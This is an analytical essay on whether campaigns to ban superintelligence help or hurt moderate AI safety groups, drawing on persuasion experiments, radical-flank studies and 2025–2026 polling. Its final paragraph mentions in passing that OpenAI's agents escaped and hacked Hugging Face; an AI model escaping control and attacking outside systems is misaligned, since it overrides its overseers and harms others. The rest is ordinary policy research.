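The effect depends on specific conditions. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found that it appeared only when the second request came soon after the first and the cause was prosocial. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (2011), citing later reviews, add that the same person must make both requests, face to face, for the same beneficiary.

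The need for both requests to come from the same person weakens the political argument most. If a large request worked by making the small one look modest by comparison, it shouldn't matter who made the large one. Since it does matter, the effect probably depends on how the person asked feels towards the requester, such as wanting to return a concession, feeling guilty or wanting to seem decent. A senator who turns down MIRI may feel a little guilty towards MIRI, but has no reason to make it up to Encode. Experiments on movements with radical and moderate wings test the two-group case more directly.

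Terrier and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 168 students at the University of Provence, 42 in each condition. A volunteer for a food charity asked students to help every weekend for a year, and then to help on a single Saturday.

| What the student heard first | Agreed to one Saturday |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6% |
| The large request | 52.4% |
| The large request, with a remark that some people understandably can't accept | 31.0% |
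| The large request, with a remark that refusals were hard to understand | 73.8% |

A polite remark removed almost all of the effect, so advocates who mention a ban and quickly add that of course no senator could support one should expect little benefit from mentioning it. A disappointed campaigner ought to do better, but only if they then make the smaller request.

The technique can also backfire. UT News' *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 participants. After refusing an extreme request, people who tended to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to a small one, such as a $10 donation. Most people in both groups agreed when the researchers made only the small request. A conversation about the fate of humanity probably encourages abstract thinking, though none of these experiments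 involved one.

### First offers

Anchoring is more likely to work across groups. An anchor is a first number or demand that pulls later judgments or offers towards itself. In 2001 Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had MBA students negotiate deals such as the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. Higher opening offers went with higher final prices, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.40 in three small groups of 16 to 20, even though these negotiators also had other relevant figures to consider, such as their own limit or the other side's.

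Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, combined 19 results from simulated negotiations, including these, and found an average correlation of 0.497 between the opening anchor and the outcome. The correlation was lower, at 0.38, when the negotiator knew a good deal about the other side's position, and 0.37 among experienced negotiators, though both figures come from few studies. Congressional staff are experienced and get plenty of information from industry lobbyists, so the lower figures are the better guide.

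In several studies that Orr and Guthrie describe, the person deciding was not buying anything, which makes these studies closer to politics than haggling is. In one, law professors asked insurance professionals how much they would pay to settle a claim after a car accident. Some learned that the policy covered up to $150,000 and others up to $500,000. Nobody recommended paying the full amount, but the most they would pay averaged $51,111 in the first group and $79,352 in the second. A similar test on insurers found no significant effect. In Germany, judges read about a rape case in which the prosecutor asked for either two months or 34 months in prison. They gave sentences of under 19 months after the lower request and nearly 30 months after the higher one. The effect was similar when the recommendation came from a computer science student.

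Given these results, a demand for a ban could plausibly influence a legislator who rejects it and never hears from the campaigners again. But an anchor works best on the quantity it describes. Fritz Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The question affected their estimates of its height much more than of its width. A ban on superintelligence and a requirement to publish safety plans may be as different as height and width. Anchoring seems more likely to help where both camps argue over the same number. A legislator who has just read MIRI's proposed compute limit might choose a lower threshold for audits than one who has heard only ARI's much higher one. The same could apply to fines and deadlines for reporting incidents.

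### When the opening offer is offensive

Overly extreme first offers may also backfire or lead to an impasse, according to work by Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) cited in *When your anchor sinks your boat*. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, reports that recipients feel insulted and angry. It measures both the benefits and the costs across 90 studies with 16,334 participants.

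Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious first offers improved the final deal by 1.14 standard deviations compared with moderate ones, which is a very large effect. Ambitious offers also made deals less likely, by 0.42 standard deviations, and left recipients less satisfied, by 0.40. When the researchers corrected for the tendency to publish striking results, some methods reduced the benefit to between 0.32 and 0.56, but the other two effects hardly changed. The evidence on failed talks is thin because it comes from only seven studies.

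Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 1,052 Americans played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers angrier and more likely to expect the talks to fail. In the second, 1,069 people negotiated over a café with several issues to settle, and the opening offer had a weaker effect on counteroffers. An AI bill has more parts than a café sale, so anchoring should have less effect there than in a negotiation over price alone.

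Negotiation researchers have often left failed talks out of their results, which makes ambitious offers look better than they are. Anyone who judges ban advocacy only by the AI bills that passed will make the same mistake.

### From the laboratory to the legislature

Neither effect needs every condition in the table below. The first five conditions apply to the large-request technique, the sixth mainly to bargaining, and the last to anchoring.

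| Condition | One group makes both requests | One group demands a ban, another seeks testing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The same person asks twice | Yes | No |
| The second request is a real concession | Only if the group would settle for it | No, because the second group never asked for more |
| The second request comes soon | Possible within one meeting | Only by coincidence |
| The requests are face to face | In lobbying meetings | In lobbying meetings, but not in open letters or news reports |
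| Both serve the same prosocial cause | Yes | Usually |
| The other side must make a deal | Only under pressure to pass something | Only under pressure to pass something |
| Both demands are on the same scale | For compute limits, fines and deadlines | For compute limits, fines and deadlines |

FLI comes close to meeting the first condition, but it began its campaign for more ordinary safety rules four months after its Statement on Superintelligence, and in the experiments the delay had to be brief.

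Both sides in a laboratory negotiation usually want a deal, but a legislator can reject every proposal and keep current law. A ban campaign could give legislators a reason to want a deal if it became strong enough to frighten people. Suppose that rejecting a testing bill left a 10% chance of a ban at 10 later, and that passing the bill removed that chance. If the deciding legislator at 4 weighs each point of distance equally, rejecting the bill would leave her an expected 3.3 points from her ideal instead of 3 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6). Her ceiling would therefore rise from 7 to 7.3.

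The threat of a ban has a larger effect on those who prefer the status quo. An AI company whose ideal is current law, at 1, would normally accept nothing stricter. Facing a 10% chance of a ban, it would accept anything up to 1.9. A serious ban campaign might therefore soften the industry's opposition to weak rules without making the deciding legislator much more ambitious. This requires the ban to have a real chance of passing, whereas anchoring can work even if nobody would accept the opening demand.

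### Campaigners who mean it

Most campaigners for a ban are not bargaining for a weaker policy. MIRI and Stop AI, for example, are unlikely to tell a senator that they will stop campaigning if the senator supports audits.

This weakens the threat. A company might accept audits to end the campaign for a ban, but the campaigners would keep going. The threat of a ban gives nobody a reason to support an audit bill unless passing the bill makes a ban less likely. The threat can still work if much of the campaign's strength comes from worried members of the public who would be satisfied with audits, though the campaigners themselves might regard that outcome as a defeat.

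Sincere campaigners can also make a modest bill look like a first step towards a ban. A senator who would be happy with audits may vote against them if their loudest supporters say that audits aren't nearly enough. Work by Ali and colleagues suggests this worry has some basis, because their agenda setter wins a series of votes to reach an outcome that voters would never have chosen directly. The senator has less reason to worry if the committee chair is a moderate, because the campaigners can't schedule those votes themselves.

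Advocates who only pretended to want a ban would avoid some of these problems, because they could freely settle for less. But AI safety advocates discuss their strategy on public websites, where a bluff could be discovered, and they would then lose the credibility that both camps depend on.

A campaigner who sincerely prefers a ban but also values audits can do better by asking for the ban and, after the refusal, asking for audits in the same meeting. This would meet most of the conditions from the experiments. It isn't a full concession, because the campaigner will keep asking for a ban, so any pressure on the other side to return the favour might be weaker. Guilt and the wish to look decent could still lead them to agree. MIRI would probably find it hard to make the second request enthusiastically.

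## Experiments on radical and moderate wings of movements

Demands for a ban and requests for audits usually come from different groups, so research on how a movement's radical wing affects support for its moderate wing is more relevant than the haggling experiments. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and it can help or harm the moderates.

MIRI's call for a ban could help Encode through contrast, because someone who has just read MIRI's proposals may find the audits Encode proposes mild. It could also hurt Encode through contamination, if the same reader decides that people who worry about AI are cranks and assumes Encode's staff are too. Both effects can occur in one person. A senator might think Encode far more sensible than MIRI and still be less willing to work with either than before hearing about the ban.

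### Haines and the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while studying whether Black radicals had damaged the American civil rights movement, as many people believed. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's 1988 book, reports that he tracked the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group, lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had pushed white donors towards the moderates. He made a similar argument about Congress, which passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis but used them to meet the moderates'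 long-standing demands.

Morgan recommends the book but points out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. The seven organisations did not include the Black Panthers or Black Muslims, who are important to Haines's argument. It is also hard to tell what caused what. Donors might have given more because the movement was winning. A group might even turn radical because moderates already attract most of the support, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

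*Radical Flank Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Haines, defines how radical a group is by how legitimate its objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outside audiences. By that definition, a ban on superintelligence could be radical to a senator but ordinary to the senator's voters.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

To test cause and effect, Simpson and colleagues randomly assigned what people read. Their first experiment had 1,116 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with an equal mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Everyone read about two animal rights groups. They first read one of four descriptions of a companion group, then the same description of a moderate group called People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations outside factory farms. The companion group wanted either better conditions on factory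 farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it pursued this either with peaceful marches and teach-ins or by blocking traffic, dousing streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence.

The second experiment had 1,656 participants and was about climate groups. The companion group demanded either that fossil fuels in cars and buildings be phased out over 15 years (the moderate demand) or that all use of fossil fuels end within a year (the radical demand). In the extreme versions, the group's activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

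The table gives average support for the moderate group, which participants rated on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and a 100-point scale in the second.

| The companion group's demand and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
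| Radical demand, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Across both demands, extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, about a seventh of a standard deviation each time. People who had read about stone-throwing rated the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. This was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

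A radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. It made people identify with the moderates slightly more in the first experiment, but not in the larger second one. The demand had a much larger effect on support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the companion group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when that group wanted to end all use of animals, about twice the fall that extreme tactics caused.

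This matters for AI because most ban advocacy, except Stop AI's, makes a radical demand by peaceful, lawful means. If the results carry over, campaigners can't expect the demand alone to make audits more popular, and they will probably lose support themselves, at least among people who find a ban extreme. That would hurt FLI and ControlAI most, because they also ask for milder rules and need people to listen when they do.

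The closest match to ban advocacy is the comparison between the top two rows of the table, where the companion group is peaceful and only its demand changes. In both experiments, the moderates did slightly better when that demand was radical, by 0.22 points and 1.75 points. Assuming that equal numbers of people read each version, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.07 to 0.50 and from −2 to 5.5. The true effect could easily be zero, but serious harm to the moderates looks unlikely, at least when people read about both groups in one sitting.

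Simpson and colleagues suspect that demands matter less than tactics because the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good. Another possibility is that the demands weren't radical enough. Participants in the climate experiment rated the extreme tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the radical demand only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. If the benefit to moderates grows in proportion to this difference, the radical demand should have raised support for moderates by about 2 points, which an experiment of this size would often miss. A demand that people found as radical as the extreme tactics might therefore help moderates too.

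Two features of the design limit what AI advocates can learn from the experiments. First, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, reading about the groups in quick succession probably favours contrast, while a longer gap might favour contamination. Second, every participant read about a companion group, so the experiments compare a radical companion with a moderate one, not with none. They are therefore better evidence about the effect of MIRI switching to asking for audits than about the effect of MIRI closing down.

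### A partial replication

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran similar experiments with violent companion groups. In the first, 485 people in the UK read a made-up news article about students protesting against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. When a second student group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, much more than Simpson and colleagues found.

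The second experiment, with 455 Americans and two groups campaigning against fracking, was less encouraging. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83 when the other group was violent, which was not statistically significant. The violent group had less support beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). People who already sympathised with environmentalism did support the peaceful group more when the other group was violent, but support among other people hardly changed. If AI works the same way, contrast with a radical group would mostly make existing supporters of regulation keener, which is less useful to a moderate group than winning over sceptics.

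In the fracking experiment, both groups wanted to ban fracking and differed only in their tactics. Dasch and colleagues therefore add to the evidence that a violent group can help a peaceful one in the same movement, but they did not test whether a group that wants a ban helps a group that wants inspections.

### When protest hurts the cause

An earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, *The activist's dilemma* (2020), reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. People read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, by movements that included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns. Extreme actions lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Sharing the protesters' politics did little to reduce this effect. Conservatives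 became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped Trump supporters' cars.

Activists face a dilemma because the extreme actions that can reduce public support also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. They may not notice the loss of support. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot study in which 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and the activists expected it to increase public support. An AI campaigner's confidence that the public will respond well to a tactic is therefore weak evidence that it will. The same account includes inflammatory rhetoric among the behaviour that people tend to consider immoral, so a peaceful protest may not count as moderate if protesters call AI executives evil.

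The two sets of findings are mostly compatible, because extreme protest could hurt the protesters and their cause while making a more moderate group look good. They conflict on whether extreme protest hurts the cause. Simpson and colleagues found that extreme tactics did not reduce support for climate policies or for eating less meat.

Later climate experiments haven't settled this. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a study of 8,001 people in France, found that such tactics reduced support for both the movement and climate policies. Joly found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their views of the activists' goals. An experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) found that extreme protests reduced support for the activists but increased people's concern about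 climate change and their intention to act.

Clara Vandeweerdt's research on non-violent disruption may explain part of the disagreement. Vandeweerdt found that people who saw media coverage of such protests ranked climate change as a more important issue, but turned slightly against the policy the protesters wanted. University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that when activists blocked a road to oppose new motorways in Denmark, people who saw the protest became more likely to support the motorways. An AI protest that worked this way would make voters care more about AI but like the ban less, a result that Encode could accept but PauseAI could not.

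Nearly all these experiments vary protesters' tactics rather than their demands. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which *Do protests work?* recommends, likewise compares nonviolent with violent tactics. This research is therefore a better guide to which tactics Stop AI should use than to whether MIRI should publish a treaty.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Critics of ban advocacy also worry about its usual justification, the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. Some researchers who study bias and misinformation think this claim distracts people from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, ban advocates could weaken support for modest measures even among people who have never heard of MIRI, since many of those measures also address those harms.

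*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

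The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. The only sign of such a reduction was in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and there was none in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

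This is fairly strong evidence that a few frightening headlines don't crowd out other worries. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show how such narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey participant can worry about several problems at once, but a regulator with ten staff may have to choose which ones to work on.

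Worry also does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. In their tests, messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, did better. If they are right, a ban campaign built on extinction may gain less public attention than its supporters hope, whatever its effect on the moderates.

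Researchers have also begun to study more specialised audiences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that did not discuss existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard. A talk is a more realistic form of persuasion than a headline, but the audience chose to attend, and a before-and-after survey can't show how their answers would have changed without the talk.

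None of these AI studies measured whether hearing one group demand a ban changes support for another group that wants audits. They varied the danger that participants read about, whereas the dispute within the movement is about which policies to demand publicly. The best available evidence on how one group's demands affect support for another still comes from experiments using fictional campaigners against meat and fossil fuels.

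### What a survey experiment leaves out

Random assignment makes survey experiments very good at showing how people react in the few minutes after they read about a group, usually a fictional one. But opinions about AI safety groups will form over years, and reactions can change with time. Protesters disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, to draw attention to animal welfare. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* reports that the protests worsened public attitudes towards animals in the short term, but that these effects appeared to fade and attitudes had improved after six months.

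The helpful effects of a radical wing may also fade. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) studied how two German climate groups appeared in the news. Fridays for Future is known for authorised marches, and Last Generation for blocking traffic. The study used a language model, checked against human raters, to judge how favourable 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments were towards the groups. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% in left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% in right-leaning ones. Over longer periods, the helpful effect disappeared, and among left-leaning commenters it reversed. Their support for Fridays for Future grew more slowly after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage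 of Fridays for Future itself.

This study was not an experiment, and people who comment on news articles are not typical. Still, the split between left and right makes Simpson and colleagues' finding that party made no difference less reassuring. Their participants read neutral descriptions of unfamiliar groups, whereas the German readers already had opinions about the protesters, which their newspapers had reinforced for years. AI safety groups are now more like the unfamiliar groups, since most voters have never heard of them, but their situation will become more like that of the German protesters the more people associate a ban with Bernie Sanders.

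Experiments also leave out organised opponents. Simpson and colleagues warn that the helpful effect could shrink or reverse if a movement's enemies persuade the public that its moderates and radicals are one group. AI companies' lobbyists have good reason to try this. Moderates can respond by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) studied the Texas women's movement, which campaigned for an equal legal rights amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, and concluded that conflict within a movement can benefit it by contributing to a radical flank effect. On that evidence, a public dispute between Encode and MIRI could help Encode's bills.

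Most importantly, the participants are not legislators, who have to consider donors, party leaders and the next election. Because of a ban campaign, a legislator may support a bill less while privately thinking better of the people who wrote it.

### The missing experiment

A more useful experiment would show all participants the same proposal from a moderate AI safety group, such as a bill requiring audits and incident reports, and vary what they read beforehand. Six versions of the earlier reading would cover most of the dispute.

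| What participants read first | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| An article that has nothing to do with AI | Support for the bill when nobody demands a ban |
| A group that also wants audits | The effect of a second moderate group |
| A group that wants a six-month pause | The effect of demanding a pause |
| A group that wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | The effect of demanding a conditional ban |
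| A group that wants to prohibit superintelligence permanently | The effect of demanding a permanent ban |
| A group that wants the conditional ban and blockades an AI company's office | The effect of the tactics, with the demand unchanged |

The main outcome should be support for the bill, because a group can become more popular without increasing support for its bill. The researchers should also ask whether participants believe the moderate group's factual claims, which directly tests its credibility, and how much AI would affect their vote. Asking which group wanted which policy would help, since contamination should be worse among people who can't remember. A random half of participants could read a statement from an industry lobbyist who treats the groups as one, and a separately drawn random half could wait a week before seeing the bill.

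Researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a bit smaller than the effect of tactics in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. The total would be about 9,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. Testing whether the lobbyist's statement or the delay changes the effect would require more than 9,400.

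Advocates could also run an experiment on real legislators without deceiving anyone. Suppose a group that wants a ban and a group that wants audits agree on a list drawn from the more than 7,000 American state legislators. The ban group offers a briefing to a random half of them. A few weeks later the audit group asks all of them for a meeting, and the researchers record who accepts, who sponsors the bill and how everyone votes. If 20% of legislators would normally accept a meeting, the experiment could detect a fall to about 17%. Legislators talk to one another, so some who weren't offered the briefing would hear about the ban group anyway, which would make any effect look smaller. Randomising whole states would mostly solve that problem but leave only 50 units to compare. Because one group will probably dislike the result, both would have to promise in advance to publish it.

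## What polls show about public support for a ban

When pollsters ask Americans whether they support a ban or pause on advanced AI, about two-thirds usually say yes, but about two-thirds prefer mandatory safety standards when the question also offers that option. Both results are probably right. They suggest that demanding a ban alienates few voters, although a ban is the first choice of only about a fifth.

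### Asking about a ban on its own

The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress asked voters about Sanders and Casar's bill soon after they announced it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey that Verasight funded itself. The communications firm Bryson Gillette has run two relevant surveys. FLI published the earlier one, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes the later one. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarises a YouGov poll in Britain.

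| Pollster and date | Sample | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% support |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds support |
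| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Let companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

FLI's involvement doesn't seem to explain these results, because Verasight found about as much support without any campaign group behind its poll. The wording may have raised support slightly. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause. Data for Progress combined a temporary pause and a permanent prohibition in one question, so voters who wanted only the pause had to support both or neither. Support is also fairly mild. Only 36% of Verasight's respondents strongly favoured the pause, though just 5% strongly opposed it.

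The 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette is the best guide to how many people want a permanent ban. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned both the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics fear. Afterwards, 64% thought developers should either never build such a system (30%) or build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. A conditional prohibition like the one in FLI's Statement therefore has roughly twice the potential support of Stop AI's permanent ban.

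### Making people choose

Forced-choice questions make people pick between stated alternatives. The main ones on this subject come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026. The institute has a stake in the answers. According to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, it exists to persuade policymakers and the public that AI needs oversight because superintelligence could be catastrophic, and it has a sister organisation that does advocacy.

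Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. In each case, the rest were unsure. The ban in these questions would have stopped developers from building any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. This is closer to PauseAI's demand than to a prohibition on superintelligence, because even a slightly better chatbot would be illegal.

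Campaigners could fairly object to the description of the standards, which would require companies to install guardrails that prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The case for a ban is that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Voters who chose the standards may have thought they were getting the safety of a ban without its drawbacks. If the government strictly enforced such a standard and no company could meet it, this would amount to a ban.

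In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is very close to what FLI's Statement demands. Campaigners can therefore cite 82% support for a conditional ban, while opponents can cite 21% from the same 1,007 people. The 82% is probably too high, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when nobody mentions a drawback. Support for prohibiting only superintelligence is probably higher than 21%, but the institute didn't test that option against standards.

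Poll questions that force a choice can also include the opposition's favourite argument, which in AI policy is usually China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Napolitan News Service (2026) instead presented falling behind China as a risk of regulation. It asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% thought light regulation was riskier, while 33% thought strict rules were and 23% weren't sure. If even strict rules lose that much of their lead, a ban would presumably lose support too once opponents advertised against it.

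### How one public gives both answers

Voters could produce these results without being confused. Suppose each voter ranks a ban, mandatory standards and no regulation, and everyone whose favourite is a ban or no regulation puts mandatory standards second. The division below then fits all three of the institute's results.

| Favourite | Second choice | Last choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
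| Ban | Standards | No regulation | 21% |
| Standards | Ban | No regulation | 42% |
| Standards | No regulation | Ban | 9% |
| No regulation | Standards | Ban | 8% |
| Unsure whether a ban is better than no regulation | | | 20% |

People in the top two rows, 63% in total, prefer a ban to no regulation, but only those in the top row also prefer a ban to standards. In total, 66% prefer standards to a ban. Of these, 59 points come from the other three groups with a clear ranking and seven from people in the bottom row, who can prefer standards to a ban without knowing whether they prefer a ban to no regulation.

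A support-or-oppose question leaves respondents to supply the alternative, and the obvious one is current law. As Mousicos notes, the United States had passed no federal AI laws by the end of October 2026. Most Data for Progress respondents were therefore probably comparing the Sanders and Casar bill with almost no regulation. The table predicts 63% support in that case, and Data for Progress found 68%. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size between samples this small, and the two questions described different bans.

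On these figures, 63% of people would support a ban over no regulation, but two-thirds of them (42 points) would rather have standards. Encode could win their support with an audit bill, and PauseAI would struggle to keep it once the bill passed. Only 17% prefer no regulation to a ban. A ban campaign seems most likely to put off these voters, and about half of them don't much want standards either.

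The same effect is clearer in the institute's questions about data centres, because the wording of the ban stayed identical. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% wanted the ban and 21% wanted to allow the data centre. When the alternative included guardrails and job protections such as retraining, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% wanted to allow the data centre. So at least 19% of voters would support the ban only if the alternative lacked these measures.

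More people kept supporting the data centre ban than the ban on powerful AI, possibly because data centres are also large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Safety rules for AI models would not address concerns about electricity bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

Australians seem to respond similarly. In the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), the most popular option was a balanced approach that kept people safe and allowed innovation. Without that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones.

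Campaigners for a ban therefore have a reason to worry about modest laws. If Congress passed mandatory standards, voters would compare a ban with those standards instead of with nothing, and support could fall from around two-thirds towards a fifth. The bargaining model predicts the same for legislators. Moderates have the opposite incentive, because while there is no federal law they can tell a reluctant senator that the public would prefer even a ban to doing nothing.

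### Which ban?

Support also depends heavily on what the ban would cover. In a British survey published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea than a good one. The other policies included legal liability for companies, labels on AI-generated content and limits on exports. Yet just 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying. YouGov's finding of 60% support for a ban on smarter-than-human models is consistent with these results if Britons distinguish AI in general from AI that surpasses people.

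According to the magazine *The Argument*, American voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has already made the most difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were optimistic about scientific advances.

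A campaigner who tells voters that AI should stop will therefore probably do worse than one who says nobody should build superintelligence yet. Opponents can exploit the difference by describing any ban as a ban on AI. The Sanders and Casar bill makes this a little easier because it would also ban human-level AI. Voters might tolerate that, since 56% of the adults in FLI's survey thought developers should never build AI as good as human experts, or should build it only after confirming it was safe. But the 68% who liked the proposal may not have had such a low threshold in mind.

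### Is opinion moving?

The large majorities in polls from 2025 and 2026 are not new. Soon after the 2023 pause letter, considerably more Americans supported a pause than opposed it, and support was only slightly lower when the question was worded more neutrally. In 2024, TIME reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing ahead.

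Since then the public has probably become somewhat more worried. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same question in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the past year, after two years of slow improvement. Among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%. A YouGov headline reports a similar trend in Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*). The Office for National Statistics (2026) found in June that 38% of adults there saw more risks than benefits in AI, while 13% saw more benefits than risks.

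Answers about the pace of AI have been more stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, which found 64%. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and two members of Congress proposed a ban. The questions weren't identical, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, but the results show no sign of a surge in this view.

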